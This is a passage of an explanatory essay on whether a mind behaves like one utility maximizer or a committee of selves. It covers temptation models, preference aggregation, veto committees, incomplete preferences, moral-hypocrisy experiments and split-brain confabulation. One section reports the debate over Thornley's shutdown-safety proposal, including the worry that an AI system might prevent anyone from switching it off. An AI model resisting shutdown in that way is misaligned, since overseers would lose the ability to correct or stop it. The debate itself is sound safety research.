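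The two selves help explain why the dieter books in the morning. The short-run self in charge at breakfast gains nothing from tonight's cake, so the long-run self can overrule her with almost no effort. The same reasoning applies to money. A person in a bank, away from the shops, can easily leave savings in her account, but she needs self-control to avoid spending the cash in her pocket. Fudenberg and Levine infer that people will spend all of a small, unexpected sum if they receive it in cash and save more of it if it goes into a bank account.

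They also consider a cost of self-control that rises faster than the pleasure given up. Suppose it is the square of that pleasure, and that the dieter can choose from three desserts:

| Dessert | Pleasure at the table | Overall value before self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0 | 5 |
| Sorbet | 1 | 3.5 |
| Cake | 2 | 0 |

With only coffee and sorbet available, coffee is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and she chooses it. If the waiter adds cake, coffee is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and sorbet is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so she chooses sorbet, although she never wanted the cake overall. Her switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the starlings seemed to do before researchers allowed for their hunger. One maximization still explains both choices, but no fixed ranking of the desserts does. Fudenberg and Levine consider such costs because people find temptation harder to resist when another mental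 task occupies them.

Fudenberg and Levine's original model had a problem with timing. Suppose each short-run self lasts for one minute and the cake takes five minutes to arrive. The self who orders will never taste it, so she would refuse it without any effort, which is absurd. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), Fudenberg and Levine accept that the model is too sensitive to such details. They correct it by giving the short-run self some concern for the near future, and they add a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has recently used.

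### Two consistent selves, one inconsistent person

Fudenberg and Levine's short-run self cares only about the present. But a person can also be inconsistent over time when both selves would keep to their own plans, as with the drinker's patient and impatient systems. Suppose two selves have equal influence and both discount exponentially, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with a factor of 0.5. Their joint weight on a reward is the average of their separate weights.

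| Periods until the reward | Patient self | Impatient self | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

When the pair is offered 10 units now or 14 in the next period, it compares 10 with 14 × 0.7, or 9.8, and takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by two more periods, their discounted values are 5.3 and 5.98, so the pair prefers the 14. The patient self prefers the 14 in both cases, and the impatient self prefers the 10. The pair's choice changes because the impatient self has little influence over decisions about distant rewards.

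Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that changing how the selves are combined would not help. If their discount rates differ, any joint utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be inconsistent over time, unless it simply copies one self. A weighted sum of the selves' utilities is always more impatient about the present than about the future. An even spread of discount factors between 0 and 1 produces Ainslie's hyperbola with k equal to 1.

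Using a compromise discount factor in every period would make the pair's choices consistent, but it could also lead them to reject a deal they both want. Suppose they use 0.7, which lies between their own factors, and are offered a deal that gives 48 units immediately, takes away 140 in the next period and gives 100 in the one after that. The patient self values the deal at 48 − 126 + 81, or 3, and the impatient self at 48 − 70 + 25, also 3. At the compromise factor it is worth 48 − 98 + 49, or −1, so the pair would turn it down.

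Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that the theorem assumes the pair will apply the same joint preferences whenever it chooses. The pair can be consistent if the patient self gains influence over time. To keep to the original plan, her share of influence would have to rise from 50 per cent to 76 per cent after two periods. The pair would then value 14 units in the next period at about 11.3 and would still prefer them to 10 units immediately.

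Millner and Heal give the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers. An adviser who started over with equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her fun. The same reasoning may not apply within one person. A dieter's craving for cake will probably be about as strong next month as it is tonight, however many slices she has already eaten, so assuming equal influence at every dinner seems more realistic for her.

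Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers showed extra impatience about the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. But Millner and Heal object that each choice was a single decision between fixed streams of payments. The choosers never had to decide later whether to keep to a plan, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would have abandoned one.

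### Do people want smaller menus?

The models disagree about a dieter who is confident that she will refuse the cake. She has no reason to avoid a menu that includes it under beta-delta discounting, but she does if refusing is unpleasant. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested this with gossip instead of cake. Participants did a tedious task for money and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked having no access to the story, having the choice, and having to take the story. A random procedure then sometimes gave the choice to people who had asked not to have it.

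Between 23 and 36 per cent of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked being without the story first, having the choice second and having to take it last. The dieter's menus have the same ranking, with values of 10, 7 and 4. Only 2.5 per cent of participants ranked the options as standard models of present bias predict for someone who expects to give in.

Someone who is unsure whether she will give in could produce the same ranking as someone who expects to resist with effort, so Toussaert asked participants what they expected to do. Nearly all those with the self-control ranking expected to resist, and only one of them read the story when given the choice. Among the other participants who had the choice, more than 20 per cent read it. People also did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took effort, though distraction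 would have the same effect.

This is good evidence that some people dislike temptations they can resist. It is weaker evidence against beta-delta discounting, since few people would expect to give in to a temptation as mild as a stranger's anecdote. Drinkers and dieters might give a different result. In a separate study that Toussaert describes, participants in a weight-loss challenge chose which foods a lunch reimbursement would cover, and many wanted it to exclude unhealthy ones. But she could not observe what they then ate, so it is unclear whether they feared giving in or merely disliked having to refuse.

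Whether resisting temptation is unpleasant matters for policy. A ban on smoking in public places helps people who would otherwise smoke. If resisting is unpleasant, the ban also helps former smokers who would have resisted anyway, so counting only the cigarettes it prevents underestimates its benefits. A tax might do nothing for these former smokers, because they already don't buy cigarettes.

Demand for commitment is harder to find outside the laboratory. There is "Arguably not much" evidence of it in the field, according to lecture slides from Columbia University's *Temptation and Self Control*. New Year's resolutions and gym memberships may be informal examples, but behavioural economists created most of the formal schemes. One of the largest, the website stickK, had recorded 424,000 commitments, which the slides describe as relatively small in scale. Christmas clubs are a better example,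 because people used these savings schemes for years even though they paid no interest and were less flexible than a normal account.

Low demand for commitment is a problem for these models unless people fail to foresee their temptations or value flexibility more. High demand can also be misleading. Someone who doesn't care which menu she gets, or who misreads the question, may tick the smaller one, and a researcher would record a wish for commitment that she doesn't have. Also offering the opposite restriction would help to detect this. If a dieter accepts a menu without dessert and, on the same form, one with only dessert, her choices probably don't reveal a self-control problem.

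### Two systems for valuing rewards, or one

Fudenberg and Levine argue that a model with two selves fits the evidence about the brain better than one with a separate self for each period. They cite a 2004 brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues, which associated impulsive short-term choices and planned long-term choices with different brain areas. On this view, one system responds to immediate rewards and another weighs the future. The alternative view is that the brain has a single signal of value, which is weaker the longer a reward is delayed.

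Both views can explain greater brain activity for immediate rewards. Cake tonight is usually worth more to a person than the same cake next week, so an area that tracked overall value would also respond more strongly to tonight's cake. A better test would compare an immediate reward with a larger delayed one that the person values equally. A separate impatient system should respond much more to the immediate reward, whereas a single value signal should respond equally to both.

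In the experiments, magnetic pulses changed people's choices but not their valuations. This result fits a single valuation with a separate mechanism for controlling behaviour better than it fits two competing valuations. It is also compatible with much of Fudenberg and Levine's proposal, since the two selves in their model agree about how much they would enjoy the cake.

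## A committee choosing a pizza

A long-run and a short-run self can make the same choices as one person who dislikes temptation, but a patient and an impatient self with equal influence cannot. Whether several utility functions amount to one therefore depends on the rule that combines them as well as on what they value. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, approach the problem through an example about themselves. They have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

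| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John agree that sausage is best, cheese is worst and pepperoni is better than mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David likes more than pepperoni and John likes less than mushroom.

### Majority voting

Two people who disagree can only tie, so suppose a friend, Mary, joins them on a night when the restaurant has no sausage. She likes mushroom best, then anchovy, then pepperoni. John and David outvote her for pepperoni over mushroom. John and Mary outvote David for mushroom over anchovy, and David and Mary outvote John for anchovy over pepperoni. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. If the group would pay a little for each change it votes for, a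 waiter could use it as a money pump, charging it again and again to switch pizzas around the cycle.

The voters needn't be people. Someone who judges toppings on taste, price and healthiness, and takes whichever wins on two of the three, can go round the same circle. In the 1950s the mathematician Kenneth May asked students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Each partner was the best of three on either intelligence, looks or wealth. A substantial minority of the students chose in a circle, as they would if they picked whichever partner was better on two counts. (Nobody had to marry anyone, so the students may have used a cruder rule than they would in life.)

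The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) lists his four conditions for a rule that combines members' rankings into a group ranking. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings and respect unanimous preferences. The group's ranking of two options must not depend on a third, and no member may be a dictator. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking.

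### Weighted sums

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only the order in which each member ranks the options. A rule that adds up utilities also uses the strength of each preference, and it avoids cycles. With equal weights, pepperoni scores 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3. Anchovy comes first if David has more than two thirds of the weight, and below mushroom if he has less than one third. Pepperoni beats mushroom whatever the weights, because both men prefer it.

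The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only possibility. Each member must be an expected-utility maximizer, and so must the group. Everyone must assign the same probabilities to events. Finally, if every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility function is then

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

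plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which are not negative if the group also respects unanimous preferences.

The rule has to be a weighted sum because an expected-utility maximizer values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, and only a weighted sum always turns averages of the members' utilities into averages of the group's. Suppose the group instead scored each option by the lower of the two utilities, to protect whoever did worse. If one evening out is worth 4 to John and nothing to David, and another is worth nothing to John and 4 to David, both evenings would score 0. A coin toss between them would score 2, because it gives each man an expected utility of 2, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both evenings.

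This is why the couple looking for a flat could behave like one chooser as long as their weights stayed fixed. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of John's utilities has the same effect as doubling his weight. It also doesn't guarantee that choices stay consistent over time, and the couple's wouldn't if they discounted the future at different rates.

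### Enough selves can explain anything

A theorist can explain any set of choices by positing enough selves. Suppose a diner orders from many menus drawn from the same twenty dishes, with no discernible pattern. The theorist can give her twenty selves, each with a different favourite, and say that the self whose favourite she ordered was in charge that night. The economists Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler showed that nineteen selves would be enough. The claim that she has several selves is therefore untestable until someone limits their number or specifies when each takes charge.

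Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen found a similar problem in a broad class of models that combine the selves' utilities instead of putting one self in charge. With no limit on the number of selves, these models can fit almost any choices. A model with only two or three selves can fail to fit the choices, so a good fit is more informative.

### Vetoes

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have a pizza and get a few chances to exchange it for another with a random topping. They accept only if both prefer the new one. They would exchange mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. They also won't exchange anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy.

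No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. If a missing preference meant a tie, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal too, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Like the woman torn between teaching and nursing, the committee has incomplete preferences.

Incomplete preferences aren't necessarily a defect. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names several theorists, including Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley, who deny that rationality requires completeness. It also gives ordinary reasons people fail to compare two options, such as a lack of time or the effort of working out the answer.

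Wentworth originally defended veto committees in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He pointed out that nobody can use one as a money pump, because every exchange it accepts leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. He also argued that any consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite set of options match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example.

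His main real-world example was a financial market, in which traders exchange goods only when none of them loses by it. Suppose some traders love apples and others love pears. When the apple lovers hold most of the wealth, the market as a whole will give up pears for apples at a price it would refuse if the pear lovers were rich. Its preferences depend on who has become wealthy, which an outsider can't tell from prices. Wentworth argued that selection and competition work against waste, but that there is no particular reason to expect them to work against this kind of dependence on history. He therefore guessed that humans behave more like a negotiating committee than a single maximizer.

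The mathematics supports this guess only weakly. It shows that a committee could have produced a given set of incomplete preferences, but a single indecisive person could have produced them too. Wentworth suggested that the real test would be to scan a whole human brain and look for separate optimizers, which nobody can yet do.

A veto committee can have a utility function when its members are somewhat unpredictable and consider one proposal at a time. Csaszar and Eklund convert each member's utility into a probability of approval, combine the probabilities, and find the utility that would make a single chooser approve equally often. Suppose the probability of approval follows the standard logistic curve, and a project is worth 3 to one member and −1 to the other. They approve it with probabilities of 95 and 27 per cent, so both approve it 26 per cent of the time, as often as a single chooser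 who valued it at about −1.1. In general, a veto committee behaves as if its utility were close to the lowest among its members, which makes it cautious. If any one member can approve a project alone, the committee's utility is close to the highest.

This doesn't make the pizza committee behave like a single chooser. The committee starts from a different pizza each time and still tends to keep the one it has. On the same curve, John and David would exchange mushroom for anchovy 24 per cent of the time and anchovy for mushroom 9 per cent of the time. For a single chooser comparing the same two pizzas, those figures would add up to 100.

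### A contract that removes the vetoes

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked the gains a veto committee can miss out on. Such a committee can't lose money by going in circles, but its members still have a reason to prevent missed gains.

Suppose that on ten evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and could exchange it for anchovy, and on forty evenings they have anchovy and could exchange it for pepperoni. At present John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. They would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But David would be worse off, because he would gain anchovy on ten evenings and give it up on forty.

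Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by adding chance. When the two men sign, they draw lots, and David gives up his veto only with a certain probability. Here a probability of one quarter works well:

| Arrangement | Total for John | Total for David |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 60 | 130 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 130 | 110 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/4 | 70 | 140 |

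In the last row, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and, on average, ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays at forty, so the net effect is to replace ten mushroom pizzas with ten pepperoni, which both men prefer.

The same method works whenever a system prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the members can always gain by signing another contract. Once no such pattern remains, a utility function can represent the preferences, with any options that are still unranked treated as ties. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, parts that start as a coalition have a reason to become a single utility maximizer.

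The argument works only if John and David have the same beliefs about which exchanges will come up. If David expected hundreds of chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni and John expected three, there might be no probability that both would accept.

They must also agree on terms. Any arrangement that turns an average of five to twenty of the forty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni leaves neither man worse off than under the vetoes. David would like five and John would like twenty, and if both hold out, they get no contract. Hidden preferences make agreement harder. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee every trade that would benefit them both.

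The contract is also worth signing only if it can be enforced, because whoever loses the draw would gain by backing out and returning to the vetoes. If David has to give up his veto, he gets 110 instead of 130. If he keeps it, John gets 50 instead of 60.

Friends can rely on reputation to enforce an agreement and firms can go to court, but parts of a brain can't obviously do either. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a designer could set the parts' preferences in advance, so that no contract would be needed. This is plausible for hunger and thirst, which help the same animal survive, but it gives no reason to expect agreement between parts that evolution selects for different ends.

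Markets provide a rough test. Most economists deny that a single utility function can describe a real market. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, in that case, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Yet no one has become rich this way, perhaps because the contracts are too expensive to write and enforce. If so, they may also be impractical for many other coalitions.

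### Avoiding losses without filling the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer. A system with no preference between being switched off and staying on might not spend resources to prevent either. The proposal would fail if capable systems tended to complete their preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley disputes the common claim that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility must be open to exploitation. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows which preferences a utility function can represent. It doesn't cover what happens to agents with other preferences, so the claim needs a separate argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson offers one for each of the theorem's conditions, but Thornley notes that the arguments for conditions other than completeness assume completeness. Much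 therefore depends on whether incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation.

The usual argument against incomplete preferences can be applied to the pizza. A chooser prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. She might exchange pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom, and end up with a pizza she likes less than the one she started with. Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up pepperoni, she refuses mushroom and keeps the anchovy. She never has to act against a preference, because she has none between anchovy and mushroom. Thornley assumes that her preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices.

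This policy deals with losses, but Wentworth and Lorell's complaint is about missed gains. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) covers both with a rule that compares whole plans. The chooser rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan by her own preferences, picks freely among the rest, and never switches to something worse than a plan she could have followed earlier.

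John and David's utilities can represent a single indecisive person who prefers one plan to another only when it scores higher on both sets. Over the fifty evenings, Petersen's rule stops her from refusing every exchange, because the plan in the last row of the table scores higher on both. The rule still allows many other plans. She may exchange all ten mushroom pizzas for anchovy and then exchange any number of the forty anchovy pizzas, from none to all, for pepperoni. She misses no certain gain, and she still has no overall preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

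Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the chooser has picked a plan, she behaves as though her preferences were complete. An AI system that happened to pick a plan in which it stays on might then prevent anyone from switching it off. In his view, safety depends on what the system does, so it would matter little that the system could have picked another plan.

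Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. It might walk to the water if it faced the same choice tomorrow. Thornley's proposal includes other requirements to stop a system from interfering with its off switch, so it doesn't rely on Petersen's rule alone.

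Petersen admits one exception, in which the chooser discovers options she hadn't known about. Suppose she gives up pepperoni for anchovy and then gets an unexpected offer of mushroom. Because she passed up pepperoni, she must now refuse mushroom, although she has no preference between mushroom and anchovy. Petersen proves that, under certain assumptions, surprises like this can close only some of the gaps in her preferences. If her options fall into several groups, and she can compare options within a group but not between groups, she remains free to choose among the best options from each group.

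Wentworth and Petersen disagree mainly about how long a plan lasts. Within one plan, an observer could describe the chooser as maximizing a single utility function. If she makes a new plan every day, the observer may see her choose anchovy on Monday and pepperoni on Tuesday, then refuse to pay even a penny to change either. A chooser who made one plan for her whole life would never show this pattern. Petersen's proofs show that incomplete preferences need not be wasteful, so pressure to avoid waste is not enough on its own to merge a mind's parts.

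They also show how much the contract argument depends on having separate parties. John and David gain by signing because each is a person with something to win. Petersen points out that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not a group, and it may contain nobody who could sign.

### When the members disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the members to have the same beliefs, which members of real committees seldom do. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points out that a group that acts only on unanimous preferences generally cannot rank some options when its members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities.

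But disagreement about facts also makes bets possible. Suppose John and David must choose between anchovy and pepperoni, and they toss a coin. The toss is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David. Neither cares about the weather, but David thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and John thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. They could agree to order anchovy if it rains and pepperoni if it doesn't. By their own estimates, John expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.6, and David expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 2.8, so both prefer the bet to the coin.

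Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell worked out what this implies for a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. For its plan to leave no improvement that both would accept, the machine must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to whatever has happened since, so influence shifts towards whoever predicts better. If David and John started with equal weights, one rainy day would give David four times John's weight. If each repeated the same forecast every day and it rained on eight of the first ten days, David would have 4,096 times as much.

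Each man accepts this arrangement in advance because he expects to be the one who is right. The committee's preferences among pizzas then depend on whether it rains, so it isn't a single maximizer in Harsanyi's sense. The arrangement can also be harsh on a man who was wrong about the rain, since he still cares about his dinner just as much, and he may well want to back out.

### Coalitions that stay coalitions

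Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubts that bargaining parties naturally merge into one maximizer. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) describes a mind whose goals behave like parties with their own interests. The mind also has a general drive to make its goals more systematic, and each goal bargains with that drive over how much it will change. Outside pressures affect each goal's bargaining position but don't decide the result.

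One of his reasons is that minds change the concepts they use to express their goals. For example, a medieval believer might want above all to get his soul into heaven, and then learn that there are no souls and no heaven. A fixed utility function over the fates of souls would then be of little use to him. He would have to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while alive. Parties who bargain over one utility function have to foresee every case it will cover, but if they agree on a decision procedure instead, they can deal with surprises as they arise.

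In 2025 Ngo added the example of Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value twice as much cake exactly twice as highly. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to how they divide it. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake. But an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would have good reason to break the agreement. Ngo sides with the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence condition because he thinks rational parties should be able to commit to fairness.

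Ngo also objects that a weighted sum rewards lying. With honest scores and equal weights, John and David order pepperoni whenever sausage is unavailable. If David claims that anchovy is worth 4 to him and pepperoni is worth 0, anchovy wins by 5 to 3. John can exaggerate too, and the totals soon reflect little of what either of them wants.

Ngo therefore expects parties to bargain over procedures that give them less reason to lie. For example, one party cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A cutter who divides it evenly by her own standards is sure of half, whatever the chooser wants. If she knows the chooser's tastes, she can often do better with an uneven cut, so the procedure still leaves some room for strategy. The parties could also divide up the types of decision between them, take turns at random, or vote. In the fullest version of his proposal, parts of a mind would bet against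 each other in a market to settle what the mind believes, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what the mind values.

Some readers defended merging. One argued that Alice and Bob should want an agreement that they couldn't both improve on, and that such agreements are exactly the ones that maximize some weighted sum, with a coin toss to choose the weights where necessary. Another thought that the cake example misjudges people who value cake in proportion to its amount. Suppose they have 10 units of money, and each day one person's cake costs 1 unit and the other's costs 2, with equal chances of which is cheaper. If they always split the money, each gets an average of 3.75 cakes a day. If they spend it all on the cheaper cake, each averages 5, so before they know whose cake will be cheaper, both do better with the maximizer that ignores fairness.

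Ngo accepted the reasoning but not its assumptions. Each party would have a reason to misstate what its cake costs, and to leave if it learned that it would get no more cake. Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Parties who can check each other's claims, foresee their choices and enforce their agreements would do well to merge, while others may do better with a cruder procedure they can trust.

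Ngo calls his theory speculative and raises several objections to it. Parts of a mind may not know enough about their situation to protect their interests. If training changes an AI system's goals directly, the parts may be unable to influence the change. A reader of the 2024 essay complained that it never explains what a goal is, which is a serious gap in a theory that treats goals as parties to a bargain.

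It is also unclear what would hold such a coalition together without a court to enforce its agreements. Ngo tentatively answers that if he breaks his past self's commitments, he can hardly expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now. Someone who resolves to stop drinking has to rely on much the same reasoning every Friday, and it often isn't enough to stop them.

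## People who cheat on a coin flip and call it fair

A decision to follow a coin toss, like a resolution to stop drinking, is easy to abandon when nobody else is watching. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this fact in a series of experiments. For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), they asked female undergraduates to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. According to Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, one task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was tedious and earned nothing. Each student decided alone, behind a closed door. The experimenters told her that she would never meet the other participant, who would not know that anyone had made a choice.

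When the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task. On a scale from 1 to 9, these students rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average. The four who took the dull task rated theirs at 8.4.

In the next version, the experimenters told students that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance. They also provided a coin, which half of the students chose to toss.

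| | Did not use the coin | Used the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 10 |
| Took the better task | 9 | 9 |
| Average self-rating | 3.56 | 7.11 |

A fair coin favours the person flipping it nine or more times out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time, so some of the students almost certainly cheated. As a group, the students who used the coin still thought they had behaved much better than those who didn't. The numbers are small, but Sie reports similar results from several variations. When students believed the other participant would learn how the tasks had been divided, 80 per cent used the coin, but the division of tasks stayed the same.

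In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways a person could cheat and still feel moral. She could misperceive what she had done, perhaps by losing track of which side of the coin meant what, or she could avoid comparing her behaviour with her own standards. To rule out the first, the researchers labelled each side of the coin with its outcome, but the cheating continued. They also watched secretly through a tiny opening in a covered window. Students who tossed the coin and ignored the result rated themselves at 5.56, against 3.89 for those who took the better task without a toss. The high ratings therefore did not come only from students who had won honestly. Batson, Thompson and Chen also tested and rejected that explanation in *Moral hypocrisy*.

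To test the second, the researchers hung a mirror in the room, because earlier studies had found that people who see themselves cheat less. With it there, students who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task no more often than chance would predict. When they kept the mirror but left out the remark about equal chances, some cheating returned, and a few students said something nobody had said before, that giving oneself the better task was the moral choice.

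These results suggest that the students knew the rule and knew how the coin had landed, but did not connect the two. Sie doubts that they did anything wrong. If two people kneel to help a stranger with spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet, they seem to have an equal claim to it, but someone who arrives a moment later does not. The student in the experiment also got there first, and the idea that the other participant had an equal claim came from the experimenters. Her low rating may mean only that she could have been kinder. That is a fair point about students who took the better task without tossing a coin, but it doesn't explain why others tossed one and then ignored the result.

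The students may not have deceived themselves either. *Moral hypocrisy* (2014) reports three studies with 256 people, in which participants agreed to let a coin decide how much money they got only if they could fudge the result. Anyone who insists on that condition presumably knows they could cheat. But some of Batson's students may have hoped to win fairly and looked for an excuse only after they lost.

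### Harsh on others, lenient on oneself

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno compared how people judge an unfair act when they commit it and when someone else does. Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports that 94 people took part. They could give themselves an easy task and leave a stranger a hard one, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Schwitzgebel's *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008) reports that 93 per cent gave themselves the easy task. Other participants watched someone else do the same. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own choice as fairer than observers did.

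Some participants gave their ratings while holding strings of seven digits in memory. They judged their own behaviour to be as unfair as the same behaviour in someone else (Northeastern University, 2008). To Schwitzgebel, this suggests that people's first reaction is to condemn the act whoever commits it, and that they have to do some mental work to excuse themselves. If they excused themselves automatically, participants doing the memory task would have been at least as lenient towards themselves as those who weren't.

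Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. Nobody has reported a large, direct replication of the digits experiment, but there is one of an earlier study by Valdesolo and DeSteno, in which 76 participants were lenient towards themselves and towards members of a group they had only just joined. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated that study online with 610 people, divided into "overestimators" and "underestimators" of dots on a screen, and did not reproduce the original findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as they had themselves. This is a problem for both the claim that people are lenient towards themselves and the claim that they are lenient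 towards their own group. In a second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans, participants did rate members of the opposing party as less fair than members of their own.

The effect of mental load has some newer support. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), Sun, Yang and colleagues had 150 Chinese students judge imaginary offences, some committed by the students themselves and some by other people. The average gap in leniency was 0.495 points for students with an easy memory task, 0.030 for those with a hard one, and 1.005 for those who had first done a tiring exercise in self-control. These differences are suspiciously large, given that students said the hard memory task interfered with their reading only slightly more than the easy one, and that better-controlled studies have found little or no effect from tiring people's self-control. The load result is plausible,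 but it needs a large replication before it can be relied on heavily.

### The press secretary

Kurzban attributes the judgement and the behaviour to different mechanisms. In WHYY's *Brain easily accommodates hypocrisy, deceit*, he says that one part of the head leads a person to condemn those who break moral rules, while other mechanisms lead the same person to do things that bring an advantage. Each mechanism can work well even when its output conflicts with that of the others. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, accordingly treat condemning other people as an adaptation that needs a separate explanation from conscience.

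A third kind of mechanism does the talking. Kurzban and Athena Aktipis proposed in 2007 that part of the mind specializes in managing what other people believe about its owner. In his 2010 book, Kurzban compares it to a government's press secretary, who explains policy without setting it. As Mather and Hurst (2010), in *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them*, explain the idea, the press secretary can ask other modules for information or ignore them and keep its deniability. It may also receive only information that makes a good impression. (A well-run government doesn't tell its spokesman everything, and for much the same reason.)

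On this view, contradictory representations can persist as long as no process compares them. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Her visual system represents one line as longer while she sincerely says that they are the same length. In the coin experiment, one mechanism might register that the coin favoured the other participant, while the mechanism that produces speech has only the information that there was a toss. The mirror could then work by prompting a comparison of the two.

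Kurzban concludes that nobody is being deceived in such cases. Self-deception seems paradoxical because one person would have to know the truth and also believe the lie. If one module contains the truth and another contains a flattering error, neither contains both, and there is no further self to be fooled. In *Hypocrisy*, Kurzban calls the search for a "unified author of word and deed" misguided.

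The load experiment only partly fits this account. If people's first reaction is to condemn their own unfairness, the mechanism for condemning others must have access to information about their own recent actions. The press secretary would then be hiding a judgment that another part of the mind had already made, which requires more communication between modules than if they were simply unconnected.

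### A shovel for the chicken shed

The strongest evidence that people can sincerely explain their actions without knowing the causes comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives visual information from the right of where they are looking. The right half controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left.

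In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed one such patient two pictures at once. His left hemisphere received a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere received a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken to go with the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel to go with the snow. When they asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the snowy scene, but he didn't say he was puzzled or guessing. Psychologists call such an honest but invented explanation a confabulation.

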